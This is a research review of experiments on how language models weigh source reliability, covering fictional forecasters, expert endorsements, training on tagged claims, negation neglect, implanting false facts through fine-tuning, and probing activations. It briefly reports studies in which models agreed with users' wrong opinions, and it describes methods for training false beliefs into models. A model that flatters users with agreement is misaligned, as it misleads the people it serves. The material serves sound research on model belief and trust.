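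This version is weaker evidence than the main one because Guan collected one response per prompt instead of two, and because the instructions changed both the facts about the village and the character the model was playing. A model told that it has lived among spirits all its life may answer as a believer who doesn't need a forecaster's opinion about them. Haiku, for example, lowered its credence in spiritual claims when *either* man asserted them.

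### What the record shows and how the source earned it

If disbelief isn't the reason, the model might be treating the man's 18 correct river forecasts as evidence that he observes nature carefully, which is relevant to goat pens but not to ghosts. Or its answer might depend on how he could have found out, and nothing in the prompt explains how anyone would learn that a spirit cracked the church bell.

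Guan tested this by adding one sentence about how the better forecaster works. In one version the forecaster reads a marked post in the water every morning, in another he has an intuitive sense of the river, and in a third the river spirit shows him what will happen. The forecaster's record was the same in every version. The table gives the source contrasts on natural causes.

| Model | Marked post | Intuition | River spirit | No explanation |
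|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9 | not complete | 7.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −4.7 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.2 | −0.3 | −13.1 | 3.3 |

Every model gave the better forecaster less credit on natural causes when he said his forecasts came from a spirit than when he read a post, by about 5 to 18 points. GPT-5 and Llama even trusted him less than the man who was right half the time. On spiritual causes, his credit also fell in five models and rose by only 1.1 points in Qwen.

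The intuition column shows that Haiku and Qwen penalised intuition at least as much as the spirit, so they may have been reacting to the lack of any method that someone could check. GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised the spirit more than intuition, so the content of the spirit explanation affected them too. Even the marked post lowered the contrast in four of the six models compared with no explanation, possibly because a post in the water explains his success so well that it leaves no reason to credit him with wider knowledge.

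Guan's summary measure in this experiment is misleading on its own. It measures whether crediting the spirit shifts the forecaster's influence from natural towards spiritual causes, and it was positive in all six models, by more than twice its standard error in three. It was positive because the forecaster lost authority on goat pens, not because he gained authority on spirits.

Mentioning a spirit raised DeepSeek's credence in spiritual causes from 7.0% to 29.8% even with no endorser. From that starting credence, full carry-over would have produced a contrast of 43 points, but the contrast was −0.1. A model can evidently find a claim more plausible without giving a good source any more weight on it.

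One result supports the idea that trust depends on what the track record seems to be about. When Sonnet answered as a resident, its contrast on spiritual causes was 20.8 points if the better forecaster credited the river spirit, compared with 2.0 if he read a post. Its credence in the same claims with no endorser was about 43% to 44% in both cases. Seven of the eight pairs showed the effect. In a world with spirits, a man who gets accurate forecasts from one presumably has a working connection with spirits. However, no other model showed the effect clearly, and a single response per prompt from one model is weak evidence.

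The explanation therefore seems to differ between models. To test it properly, Guan proposes a world in which one informant has a record of predictions about natural causes and another has a record of predictions about spiritual causes, with both judged on the same new claims. This crossed design would make each record relevant by construction, so the model would not have to infer whether it is.

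### Whether failure spreads further than success

As Guan recounts, the psychologists Koenig and Jaswal found in 2011 that children don't freely assume that an expert in one subject knows a lot about others, but do assume that someone incompetent in one subject is incompetent in others. For example, they trust a person who gets dogs wrong less on other subjects too. This may be reasonable, because success usually takes knowledge of the subject, whereas failure can come from carelessness, which affects everything.

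Children do not consistently limit their trust to the domains an informant knows about. Three-year-olds prefer informants with expertise in the relevant domain, according to the studies that *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* reviews. But *The Minds That Matter* cites several experiments that found a halo effect, in which children's good opinions of a person's knowledge and character went together. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* describes these as two ways of deciding whom to trust, either relying on a quick overall impression of the informant or working out what the informant is able to know. Relying on the overall impression is like a model using one score per source.

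*The Minds That Matter* uses a design close to the crossed one to distinguish a halo effect from trust limited to one domain. Children meet one robot that thinks and another that has feelings, then choose which one to learn new words from or which one to imitate in an imagined social situation. A child influenced by a halo effect would prefer the same robot for both tasks, while one who matches experts to subjects would switch robots between tasks.

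Guan's contrasts can't show whether language models share the children's asymmetry, because each contrast subtracts the result for the worse source from the result for the better one. Suppose a model assumes that strangers are right 70% of the time, so a stranger's endorsement raises its probability for a claim about a fever from 50% to 70%. An endorsement from the river forecaster with 18 correct weeks raises it to 72%, and one from the forecaster with 10 raises it to 55%. Of the 17-point contrast, 15 points come from distrust of the worse forecaster and only 2 from added trust in the better one, so most of it isn't trust in expertise carrying over from rivers to medicine.

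The contrasts of 18 to 30 points on natural causes might have the same origin. If so, these models would be stricter about expertise than they appear, and more like the children. To check this, the experimenter should again use the newcomer with no record as a baseline, and report how far each forecaster's endorsement moves the model's answer compared with the newcomer's.

Children also care how a person came to be right. Guan cites a 2011 experiment by Einav and Robinson in which four-year-olds distinguished informants who were accurate on their own from those who needed help. The models' reaction to the river spirit is similar in that the same record counted for less once it had the wrong explanation.

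### Scientists, spiritual leaders and specialist journals

Another way to test for domain limits is to use sources whose specialities the model has already learned. Such a test needs no track record, but it makes it harder to tell a judgment about reliability from simple word association.

In their experiment on research papers, Khan and colleagues compared real sources with opposite specialities. When the papers were about language, the models preferred those labelled with ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, over those labelled with CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and they preferred CVPR when the papers were about vision. The models' choices between shops similarly depended on the product, with the electronics retailer Best Buy chosen in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The topic had less effect on their choices between news outlets.

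Some choices looked more like a response to prestige. The models ranked general journals such as *PNAS* highly on every topic, and they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation even for papers on language. The models were choosing which item to recommend, and that choice may not reflect how likely they are to treat the item's claims as true.

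In Guan's first study, the models rated from 1 to 7 how credible statements were when they came from an authority on either particle physics or world religions. The statements were deliberately meaningless. One set used New Age language, such as "We must learn how to lead authentic lives in the face of delusion." The other kept the sentence structure but replaced the vocabulary with words like "entropy" and "decoherence".

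The New Age set came from an earlier survey of 10,195 people in 24 countries. They found the scientist more credible than the spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 in the sample Guan used for comparison. Guan tested each of the six models twice, once answering as itself and once as a described survey participant. With the New Age set, the models instead rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve combinations, and the ratings were practically equal in the other two. With the physics vocabulary, they rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve.

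This design crosses two sources with two domains but includes no records. Subtracting one contrast from the other gives an interaction in the expected direction in all twelve cases, ranging from 0.5 to 5.1 points on the seven-point scale. Most of the interaction came from the spiritual leader, whose rating fell in every case when he used the language of physics. The scientist's rating changed little.

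These numbers are weak evidence. Each set contained only two statements, each attributed to two speakers, so a model answering as itself saw the same four prompts per set repeatedly. There are no human ratings of the physics statements, so the human data cover only half of the crossed design. The statements are also meaningless, so a speaker's expertise can't make them more likely to be true. A model asked whether a quotation is "credible" may be judging whether the speaker would plausibly have said it, and it would be surprising for a religious leader to talk about decoherence, however reliable he is.

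In Guan's second study, hearing a trusted expert say "It's a mystery" lowered people's confidence in both scientific and religious beliefs. When models answered as those same people, confidence fell almost only for the scientific beliefs. This shows that the models applied different standards for an explanation in the two domains, but it is little help in deciding how much a source's record in one domain should count in another.

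### Experts outside their own field

No published experiment appears to test domain-limited trust directly by giving two invented sources opposite records in two domains and then measuring a model's credence in new claims from both. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, made each peer in their controlled test either reliable or unreliable throughout. Tests with real sources are limited by a lack of data. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com deserves more trust about drugs than about films, but nobody has large-scale scores for each combination of source and subject. Their study used news sites partly because these cover many subjects.

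Studies of experts come closest to testing whether models limit trust to one domain, but most either keep the expert within the right field or ignore the field. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users gave models a wrong opinion and described themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's stated level changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model.

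*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that such labels were often irrelevant to the question. For example, someone with a little machine learning training might be answering a question about school biology. When the paper's own experiments matched experts to the subject, with physicians on medical questions, the models clearly deferred more to higher-ranked experts.

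The two results are consistent with models limiting an expert's authority to the expert's field. But one study used vague skill levels that users claimed for themselves, while the other used formal credentials that the prompt attributed to a third person. *A Mechanistic View* suggests that models may discount what users say about themselves. However, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones. An experiment would need to vary only the field to show whether it was responsible.

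*Claim Framing* includes a version of that comparison, in which users claim expertise related to the question, unrelated expertise or none. This is a better test of whether the field matters, although anyone can claim to be an expert. A model that ignores the claim may be discounting the user's word rather than expert opinion in general.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) has most of the materials needed to test whether models limit their trust in an expert to that expert's field. Its endorsers range from first-year law students to senior legal counsel on legal questions, and from medical students to board-certified physicians on medical ones. In both fields, models followed higher-ranking endorsers more, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. Having the senior lawyer endorse medical answers and the physician endorse legal ones would show how much of that influence depends on knowledge of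 the subject and how much on rank. The test should also include a layperson, since a model might reasonably expect a physician to know slightly more law than a layperson.

People don't always make the distinction either. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), participants rated medical posts on X as more credible when the author's name carried a title. Ratings did not differ significantly between "MD" and "Dr.", which could mean a doctorate in any subject. Many participants may have assumed that a "Dr." who posts about medicine is a physician.

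The amount a system could gain by limiting trust to domains is easier to estimate. In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a memory that records how well each peer model does on different kinds of question. They used three small peers, one strong in mathematics, one in answering questions from retrieved documents, and one in programming. Across six benchmarks on other subjects, always following the best single peer gave 57.5% accuracy. Following whichever peer was best on each part of each benchmark gave 60.8%, a gain of about 3 points.

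The memory gives a peer's past results more weight when they came from questions similar to the new one. It represents each question as a vector and records whether the peer answered correctly. It then weights each result by the square of the cosine of the angle between the old and new questions' vectors, and reduces the weight as the result ages. A result on a very similar question, with a cosine of 0.9, gets a weight of 0.81. One with a cosine of 0.5 gets 0.25, and one on an unrelated question gets zero. Choosing the peer with the highest resulting score gave 60.7% accuracy, achieving almost all of the possible gain.

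This shows that a record of past results can support trust that varies by subject. It doesn't show that a language model can develop such trust by reading the record, because the researchers stored the results in a separate memory and wrote the rule for applying them. To test this, researchers could give a model the same results as text, listing each peer's successes and failures by question, and see whether it can work out on its own which peer to trust on each subject.

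## Testing what training teaches a model about its sources

In the tests described so far, the prompt named the source. But models learn most of what they know from training documents, which users rarely mention when they ask a question. Suppose the training text included a village newsletter that is right about rivers but wrong about medicine, and that recommends goose fat for fevers. A user later asks what brings down a fever. If the model hasn't stored where it read about goose fat, it can't consider the newsletter's record when it answers. The record can then matter only if it affected how much the model learned from the newsletter during training.

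A training test measures whether a source's reliability affects what a model absorbs from it. The experimenter trains a model on claims from sources that differ in reliability, and later asks about the claims without mentioning the sources. If reliability affected what the model absorbed, the model will more often treat a claim as true when it came from a more reliable source.

Tests that put documents in a model's prompt can't replace tests that train the model on them. In one experiment described below, a model mostly rejected the false claims in a set of documents when the documents were in its prompt, but mostly believed the claims after training on the same documents.

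### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* and published a revised version as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). From a set of 4,000 famous people, they replaced most of the names with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on short definitions and question-answer pairs. The definitions link an alias to a person, such as xyz to Cleopatra, and the question-answer pairs give facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Definitions and question-answer pairs never appear in the same training example, so the model has to connect them across documents.

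Each definition carries one of two tags, which are also random strings, so the model can't have learned anything about them before the experiment. The question-answer pairs always fit the definitions with one tag, which acts as a reliable source, and never fit those with the other, which acts as an unreliable source. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag links "abc" to Socrates, the question-answer pairs might describe abc as a king who lived in the UK.

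The first stage of training had 1,000 aliases with each tag and 400 aliases with questions but no definition. The researchers held out one question in six for testing. Compared with aliases that had no definition, reliable definitions raised accuracy on the held-out questions and unreliable ones lowered it slightly. The model had therefore learned some of the false definitions too, even though they didn't help it predict the answers it trained on.

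In the second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, without any questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases without showing the definitions or tags. Its answers matched a definition more often when that definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second.

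The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, based on 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags. It was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well during training, so a failure to memorise the unreliable ones doesn't explain the difference.

Variations on the experiment show when the effect appears:

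- When a tag was right only half the time in the first stage, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's *false* definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones.
- The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion parameters, and it grew with size.
- It mostly required the person's name to come last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".
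- It also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image classifier. In T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, it appeared on one dataset but apparently not on another.

A third tag, introduced in the second stage, makes the result harder to interpret. On the direct naming questions, the model absorbed definitions with this new tag better than those with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and when they trained the model on both stages together, it absorbed the reliable tag's definitions better. The gap between the two original tags may therefore come from the model giving less weight to the unreliable one rather than more weight to the reliable one, a possibility that an experiment with only two sources would have missed.

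### Why the model absorbs more from one tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered three explanations.

The model might have learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". To see the effect of such meanings, the researchers trained a model on the second-stage definitions alone, with those phrases in place of the random tags. It absorbed the "is" definitions better as measured by naming questions, but not by questions about attributes such as where the person lived. The explanation is also incomplete. Knowing a tag's meaning would help a model interpret a definition in front of it, but that doesn't explain why the tag would affect how much training on the definition changes the model's later answers.

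Another possibility is *selective retrieval*. The model might store every definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. If so, its activations during a question about abc should indicate which tag had defined abc. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the tag from these activations, using evenly split data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe failed with the usual word order of tag, alias and person. A second probe, trained to detect whether the alias had been defined at all, also failed. Both probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

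Implicit meta-learning occurred with both word orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model recalling the tag when it answers. A failed linear probe can't rule out information stored in some other form, and the researchers probed questions about first-stage aliases rather than the new aliases. They also suggest a weaker version of the idea, in which the model looks only where reliable definitions are stored and retrieves noise if it finds nothing there. They find this plausible but can't explain why the probe would then fail to detect the noise.

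If the probing result is right, a model can be less inclined to believe a claim from an unreliable source without recording who made the claim. Asking the model why it doubts the claim would then reveal nothing about the source.

The third explanation concerns the training process. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the model's weights in the direction, called the *gradient*, that makes those examples easier to predict. If the gradient for a definition points the same way as the gradient for the questions about that alias, learning the definition also improves the answers. The researchers compared these gradients for second-stage definitions before the model had trained on them, and found that they agreed more when the definition carried the reliable tag.

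Larger batches should weaken the tendency of gradients to align, and they did weaken the effect. The effect nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset, but the model also lost much of its accuracy on everything else, so this test doesn't isolate the cause. A different measure of alignment, the squared distance between gradients, showed either no difference or a slight one in the wrong direction. Gradient alignment has the best support of the three explanations, though it doesn't explain why the first stage aligned the gradients.

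### Two outlets that disagree

Around the same time, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used named sources that contradicted each other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For each chatbot, "TechNews" reported that it did one task and "BusinessNews" reported another. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description with no source, which agreed with one of the two outlets. TechNews's reliability was the proportion of these 40 chatbots for which the unsourced description agreed with it, and BusinessNews was right about the rest.

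The researchers then asked what the other 20 chatbots did.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had learned from evidence across many training documents which outlet to follow, and it applied this to chatbots for which it had no such evidence. The result is much stronger than the one with random tags, but it comes from a forced choice between two claims, which can make a modest difference in how much the model relies on each source look larger than it is.

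The last row should be 50% if the names make no difference. The higher figure could be due to chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots and five training runs, or GPT-3 may have associated the name TechNews with better information about chatbots. Swapping the names would distinguish between these explanations.

Berglund and colleagues' main test measured only whether the model could recall the right description. Early results were inconclusive when the model had to act as the more reliable outlet had described. In their other experiments, acting on a description was much harder than recalling it, and GPT-3 succeeded only when the training data contained many rewordings of the description. For example, it learned to answer in German from descriptions of a chatbot that does so. A training test of reliability should therefore include varied documents for each claim. Otherwise, the model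 may fail to use a claim for reasons unrelated to its source.

### Warnings that don't sink in

In these experiments, models could learn how reliable a source was from whether its claims fitted the rest of the training data. Attaching a warning to each false claim would be simpler, but this mostly failed in experiments published in 2026. The researchers named the effect *negation neglect*.

Researchers invented six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated varied documents that treated each one as fact. They then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions.

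| What the model had seen | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

The model could evidently understand the warnings, because it mostly heeded them when they were in the prompt. In training, repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Adding the true version of events, such as who really won the race, lowered the figure to 39.9%. Writing the denial into the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", lowered it much more, to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way.

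The researchers also tried four other kinds of qualifier with a smaller Qwen model, including labels marking a claim as fiction or as having only a 3% chance of being true. Average belief rose from 12% to above 97% in every setting. These labels describe a claim rather than a source's record. Even a label calling the source unreliable would only be an assertion, whereas the tags and news outlets had a history that the model could learn from. The main experiment also trained a separate model on each claim, so no model had two sources with different records to compare.

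In informal checks, the researchers found a more natural case, in which models sometimes repeated the findings of a retracted scientific paper as fact, yet correctly said that the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This is weak evidence, because the training data may have included copies from before the retraction. But it suggests that a model can rate a source correctly and still treat claims it learned from that source as true.

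One experiment tested whether a model could learn to deny the claim while training on such documents. The researchers temporarily mixed in 150 questions with answers that denied it, and the model learned to predict the documents while still denying the claim. When they removed the questions and continued training on the same documents, the model's belief in the claim quickly rose again. Training can therefore make the model treat the claim as false, but this doesn't last when training continues on the documents alone.

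Negation neglect doesn't contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results. Their unreliable tag reduced absorption only slightly, and only after 1,000 aliases had shown the model that the tag went with false definitions. In the negation neglect experiments, the model had no comparable evidence that warnings go with false claims. The negation researchers tried a small version of the obvious remedy, which is to train the model first on many claims with warnings, along with other documents that show those claims to be false. The results were mixed or negative. An experimenter who wants a model to learn that a source is unreliable should therefore supply evidence of the source's errors rather than rely on a warning label.

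### How deeply a model holds a claim

A model might repeat an unreliable source's claim but give it up more easily than a reliable source's claim. Counting answers to simple questions would miss this difference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed three tests of what they call belief depth.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also tried putting the facts in a persuasive system prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

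*Generalisation* is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. After training on documents that gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models given a fact through training or prompting usually passed this test, while directly edited models did poorly.

*Resistance to challenge* distinguished trained-in beliefs from prompted ones. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another version, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned prompted beliefs, but it mostly kept trained-in beliefs unless the claim was absurd. Longer reasoning, tested on Qwen3-32B, made no consistent difference.

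However, a single challenge isn't enough. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

To measure *similarity to real knowledge*, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Facts supplied in a prompt also passed this test, even though the model abandoned them when challenged, so the probe alone would have overstated how deeply the model believed them.

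A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B used a probe to look for any direction in the activations that separated implanted false facts from true ones, including facts the probe hadn't been trained on. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed the plausible ones, which were all the events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false events from before then.

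The experimenter can run the same checks on claims from each source. If claims from the unreliable source survive fewer challenges than claims from the reliable one, reliability has affected how firmly the model holds them, even if the model repeats both kinds equally often.

### Synthetic documents as a source of their own

All this work relies on text that researchers generated. A model might recognise such text and treat it as a separate source with its own reliability. It would then learn what the synthetic documents claim without fully believing it, and a weak response to the named source would be hard to interpret.

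Some evidence supports this worry. Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe was using features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. In an informal experiment, one of the negation researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an invented earthquake in San Francisco. When asked about the year of the supposed earthquake, the model often brought it up, then dismissed it as fiction.

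Slocum and colleagues reply that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. Some of the facts they implanted were true, and the probe had to classify these as true, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic text. They also report that implanted beliefs persisted in models that had information about the technique.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for hidden disbelief more directly. They used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from a model's intermediate layers into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In Qwen3-8B models, each trained on synthetic documents about one false fact, these words were nearly absent for that fact but appeared for other false facts, so the models didn't seem to mark their own implanted fact as false.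 But they measured only words about falsity, so they could have missed a mark meaning "fictional" or "from those odd documents".

The same study found that training on a single false fact made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones. If a model becomes more credulous in general, its belief in every source's claims may rise. The experimenter should therefore check whether the model's belief also rises for false claims that appear nowhere in the training documents.

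Comparing sources removes much of the problem. If the same generator writes every source's documents and only the source's name differs, their synthetic style can't explain why the model absorbs more from one source than from another. That style can still make the difference smaller by lowering the model's belief in all of them.

### Teaching unreliability in one domain

None of the experiments above tests whether a model can learn from training that a source is unreliable on only one subject. Each of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags was either reliable or unreliable about everyone it defined, and Berglund and colleagues' outlets wrote only about chatbots. Neither the negation experiments nor *Believe It or Not* gave a source different track records on two subjects. The crossed design used for prompts can be adapted to test this.

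The first stage teaches the model each newsletter's record. Newsletter A is right about rivers 90% of the time and about herbal medicine 50% of the time, and newsletter B has the opposite record. Each claim has two possible answers, such as whether a river flows north or south, so 50% is no better than guessing. The rivers and herbs are invented, and separate question-answer texts that name no source give the correct answers. A neutral newsletter, C, appears just as often, but nothing confirms or contradicts its claims. A fourth newsletter should appear only in the second stage, because the odd result with the new tag suggests that the novelty of a name may affect how well the model absorbs the claims attached to it.

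In the second stage, the model trains on held-out claims, which concern new rivers and herbs and have no answers in the training data. Each claim should come from A in one training run, B in another and C in a third, with the same wording across runs. Several rewordings of each document, with the answer at the end of the sentence, help the model learn the claim.

Three questions about each claim then separate what the model remembers from what it believes:

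- *Without the source's name:* which way does the river flow?
- *With the name:* newsletter A reported that the river flows north, so how likely is that to be true?
- *Recall:* which way did newsletter A say the river flows?

Suppose the questions without a name give these average credences in the new claims (the numbers are invented):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 82% | 66% | 79% |
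| Medicine | 64% | 81% | 78% |

The interaction is (82 − 66) − (64 − 81), or 33 points, so how much the model absorbs a source's claims depends on the subject. A's medical claims are 14 points below C's, while its river claims are only 3 points above, so the model has mostly learned which sources to doubt on a subject rather than which to trust.

If the interaction appears only when the question names the source, the model has learned the records but didn't use them to decide what to absorb. It would pass a prompt test and still repeat A's medical errors to a user who never mentions A. If the interaction appears only when the question doesn't name the source, reliability affected what the model absorbed, but the model doesn't apply a judgment of reliability to the newsletter itself, much as the failed probe suggested for the tags. The recall question checks for a simpler explanation, that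 the model never learned the poor source's claims.

The experiment also needs a newsletter that is unreliable about everything. If the model doesn't absorb less from that one, a failure to limit distrust to medicine isn't evidence about whether the model tracks reliability separately for each domain.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used 320 new aliases per tag and 20 training runs to measure a small difference between two tags, and measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a simple difference. Experimenters should also swap the newsletters' names between runs, so that a preference for one name isn't mistaken for a response to that newsletter's record.

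## Looking for source reliability inside the model

Most of the tests so far infer a model's trust in its sources from its answers. An experimenter who can read and change the model's activations can look more directly for an internal state that differs between reliable and unreliable sources and affects how much weight the model gives their claims.

The search usually takes six steps:

1. Choose a token and a layer at which to read the activations.
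2. Choose a label, which is the property the probe has to predict.
3. Train the probe.
4. Test it on sources and subjects that its training data didn't include.
5. Repeat the test with random labels.
6. Change the activations by patching or steering, and see whether the answers change.

Liao and Cao's study of news screenshots includes nearly all of this, so it is a good worked example. It also shows that every step of a study can give a positive result without settling whether the model represents reliability.

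### The masthead experiment

Liao and Cao showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B six articles on uncontroversial topics, each under all eight mastheads. They asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

The average score ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, a difference of about 11 in log-odds. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" would be 99.8% for the *Times* and 1% for the *Enquirer*. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Because there were only eight outlets, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. The clearest error was the *Daily Mail*, which the model scored as mildly credible although the website rates it low.

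The size of the range depends heavily on how the question is worded. Four other wordings gave ranges of only 3.3 to 4.6 log-odds, so the figure of 11 is a poor measure of how much more weight the model gives one outlet than another.

The outlets also differed in layout. The four reputable ones always appeared as broadsheets and the other four as tabloids. On pages without a masthead, the layout changed the score by about 1 log-odds, which is too little to explain the range but matters for the probes.

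### Which token and which layer

Qwen2.5-VL-7B turns text and images into a sequence of tokens and processes them through 28 layers. After each layer, every token has a list of 3,584 numbers, and the experimenter must choose which lists to read.

Liao and Cao used activations from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares this with another common choice, averaging over all the tokens. The last token is convenient because everything in the prompt can influence it, but this also means its activations mix the model's representation of the source with its representation of the claim and its preparation for answering.

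A test can separate a source's reliability from the plausibility of its claim by examining the model's activations before the claim appears. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. If a prompt says "On medicine, Ilse reports that" and then gives the claim, the activations at "that" can't reflect the claim's plausibility. A signal of Ilse's reliability there would mean that the model had computed it before processing the claim. Finding no signal would be less informative, since the model might compute her reliability only when it is needed.

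The layers that represent reliability most strongly differ between models. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) examined how models respond to cues of trustworthiness in text. The signal for these cues was strongest in the last layers of a Qwen model and from the middle layers onwards in Mistral, while another model had it at nearly every depth. Experimenters therefore usually test every layer. They should pick the best layer using one set of sources and report its accuracy on another, because the highest score among 28 layers is partly due to chance.

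### Why the label matters most

Liao and Cao trained their main probe to predict the model's own yes-or-no score. A probe like this is almost certain to work at some layer, because the model calculates its answer from the last token's activations after the final layer, so the answer must be readable there. The probe can show at what depth the answer forms, but it would do the same for a question unrelated to source reliability.

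To probe for reliability, the experimenter should label each prompt with the accuracy they assigned to the source. If the prompt says that Ilse was right in 18 of 20 weeks, the label is 86%, whatever the model answers. Pradhan and Goley similarly set their probe's labels by experimental condition. If such a probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the source's accuracy.

Labels taken from a model's answers can differ greatly from assigned labels. The two small models in Guo and colleagues' study moved towards a suggestion even when the source's stated accuracy was 0%. Based on the models' answers, this source would be labelled slightly trustworthy, while its assigned label would be the least trustworthy of all.

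Even with assigned labels, a probe could succeed by reading the model's credence in the claim, because better sources usually produce higher credences. The test can separate the two by including pairs of prompts in which an ideal observer's credence is the same but the source's reliability differs. In one prompt, a source that has been right 18 times out of 20 endorses a claim, which raises the observer's credence from 5% to 25%. In the other, the source has been right 10 times out of 20, so the credence starts at 25% and stays there. A probe for credence should give the two prompts the same value, and a probe for reliability should give them different ones.

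*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how well probing can work on another subject. The researchers gave models long strings of letters from artificial processes that switch between hidden states. At each letter, they calculated what an ideal observer who knew the process would believe about its current state, and used that belief as the probe's label. Across six models and 40 processes, the probe on the best layer predicted these beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

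Balcells and colleagues designed most of their processes so that the observer's belief contained more information than the next-letter probabilities. The two were equivalent in one family of processes, so no linear probe could show whether the model in that family represented the belief or only its prediction of the next letter. A probe trained on the model's own credibility score has the same limitation.

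The method is easy to apply to a forecaster's record. An ideal observer who starts with a uniform prior gives the forecaster's next prediction a 2/3 probability of being right after one success, 3/4 after two, and 3/5 after a failure in the third week. A probe that tracked these changes line by line couldn't be relying on the forecaster's name, which stays the same throughout.

### Testing the probe

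A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any set of labels for only 48 combinations of outlet and article, so its accuracy on its training data is not evidence that the model represents source reliability.

Before using the continuous score, Liao and Cao trained a simpler probe, which perfectly separated the four reputable outlets from the other four, even at the first layer. A probe could do this by recognising the eight names and learning which group each belongs to, without any information about credibility.

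The experimenter can test for this by giving each outlet a random label, keeping it fixed across articles, and retraining the probe. If the probe learns these labels too, it is recognising outlets. Liao and Cao's probes got 64% of the random labels right on average, compared with 100% of the real ones. The 36-point difference is called *selectivity*.

The simple probe was also perfect on outlets left out of its training data, whose names it couldn't have learned, so name recognition probably isn't the whole explanation. Page layout could explain this result, since the reputable outlets all used one layout and the rest all used the other. Using both layouts for all eight outlets would remove the shortcut.

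Eight outlets are also too few for a convincing random control. They can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, and 34 of these keep at least three of the reputable outlets together, so many "random" labels resemble the real ones. The gap between the two groups is less certain than its published p-value of 0.0001 suggests, because shuffling the labels of whole outlets would reproduce the actual split once in 70 tries on average.

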